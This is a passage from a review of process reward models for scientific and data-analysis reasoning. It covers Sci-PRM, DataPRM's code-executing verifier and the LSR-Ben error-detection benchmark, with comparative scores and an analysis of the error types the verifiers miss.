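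When choosing among sampled solutions, Sci-PRM beat majority voting by about two points on each of four benchmarks. Zhao and colleagues also compared it with an outcome reward model in reinforcement learning, and of the three science projects, this comparison answers Lee and colleagues most directly. Sci-PRM led by 0.9 to 3.7 points on three benchmarks and by 14.4 points on the fourth, a set of molecular problems. Step rewards apparently helped, though most of the evidence comes from the molecular benchmark.

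In *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026) studied agents that analyze data by writing and running code. They found that existing PRMs made two characteristic mistakes. The first was to overlook *silent errors*, in which the code runs but the result is wrong. For example, one agent reported drawing a 5.5-kilometer risk zone around proposed roads on a map of deforestation. The program saved the image without an error message, but the zone wasn't in it.

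The second mistake was to penalize exploration. An agent that opens an unfamiliar file may guess a column name, get an error message and then look up the right name. The failed guess does no lasting harm, but a PRM that treats it as an error may reject the whole analysis. On a sample of data-analysis problems, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, GenPRM-32B and ThinkPRM-14B all failed to beat majority voting.

DataPRM, Qiu and colleagues' own 4B verifier, can run code to inspect the files and results before it judges a step. It also has a middle score for mistakes that the agent can correct, so a harmless failed guess no longer counts heavily against an analysis. The researchers trained it on just over 7,000 labeled examples. They call the labeling "knowledge-augmented expert annotation", but their introduction doesn't specify whether the expert is a person or a model.

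Using DataPRM to choose among solutions raised performance by 7.2% on ScienceAgentBench and 11.3% on DABStep, two tests for data-analysis agents. It also did better than having Qwen3-235B, a model 58 times larger, score its own solutions. In reinforcement learning, it beat rewards based only on outcomes. DataPRM can inspect the data, which gives it evidence unavailable to a verifier that reads only the solution.

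### Finding errors in science and logic

All three science projects mainly report better final answers, whereas *LSR-Ben* directly tests the ability to find errors. It contains 3,595 solutions in four sciences and five kinds of logical reasoning. At least three people with relevant training labeled nearly every solution, and the benchmark includes only those on which a majority agreed after two rounds of discussion. The solutions average 13.7 steps, almost twice as many as in ProcessBench. The scores below use the same F1 as ProcessBench.

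| Model | ProcessBench | Four sciences | Five kinds of logic | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trained verifiers** | | | | |
| VersaPRM (8B) | 51.5 | 30.3 | 37.2 | 34.1 |
| Universal-PRM-7B | 77.8 | 31.1 | 26.7 | 28.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 27.5 | 25.7 | 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 42.3 | 33.4 | 37.4 |
| **Prompted judges** | | | | |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 52.6 | 23.9 | 21.0 | 22.3 |
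| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.8 | 55.1 | 55.7 | 55.4 |
| GPT-5.5, with reasoning | 80.1 | 59.9 | 58.0 | 58.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, with reasoning | 84.4 | 65.1 | 63.8 | 64.4 |

Training on many subjects helped. VersaPRM scores far below the other trained verifiers on mathematics but beats those of similar size in the nine new areas. It also beats Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a close relative of the model that labeled its data. As with AURORA, the labeling model had the reference answer, which may explain how the smaller verifier beat the larger model. *LSR-Ben* set the acceptance thresholds for VersaPRM and Universal-PRM using 40 labeled test examples from each area, which gave both some advantage.

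Most of VersaPRM's overall lead on *LSR-Ben* comes from logical reasoning, which was not among the 14 subjects it trained on. On the four sciences taken together, it does no better than Universal-PRM, which trained only on mathematics. This is surprising because the science problems come from MMLU-Pro, the source of VersaPRM's training questions, and some may be the same. VersaPRM is well ahead in biology but behind in physics and chemistry, where calculation matters more.

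False alarms do accumulate over long solutions, but outside mathematics the larger problem for PRMs is that they accept wrong steps. On flawed solutions, the four best PRMs flagged a sound step before the real error 23% of the time, which would fit a 5% false-alarm rate per step if about five sound steps came first. They missed the real error 53% of the time. The four best prompted judges, tested with reasoning switched off, flagged a step too early in 29% of cases and missed the error in 27%.

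The four PRMs are worst at detecting false statements of fact. They missed 67% of errors involving wrong background knowledge, compared with 51% of logical errors. The prompted judges missed only 29% of the knowledge errors, while VersaPRM missed 70% despite its training in many subjects. This may be a limit of the labels. A judge can use background knowledge to mark a step as wrong, but the label doesn't include the relevant fact, so the PRM can't use that fact to detect the same falsehood in different words.
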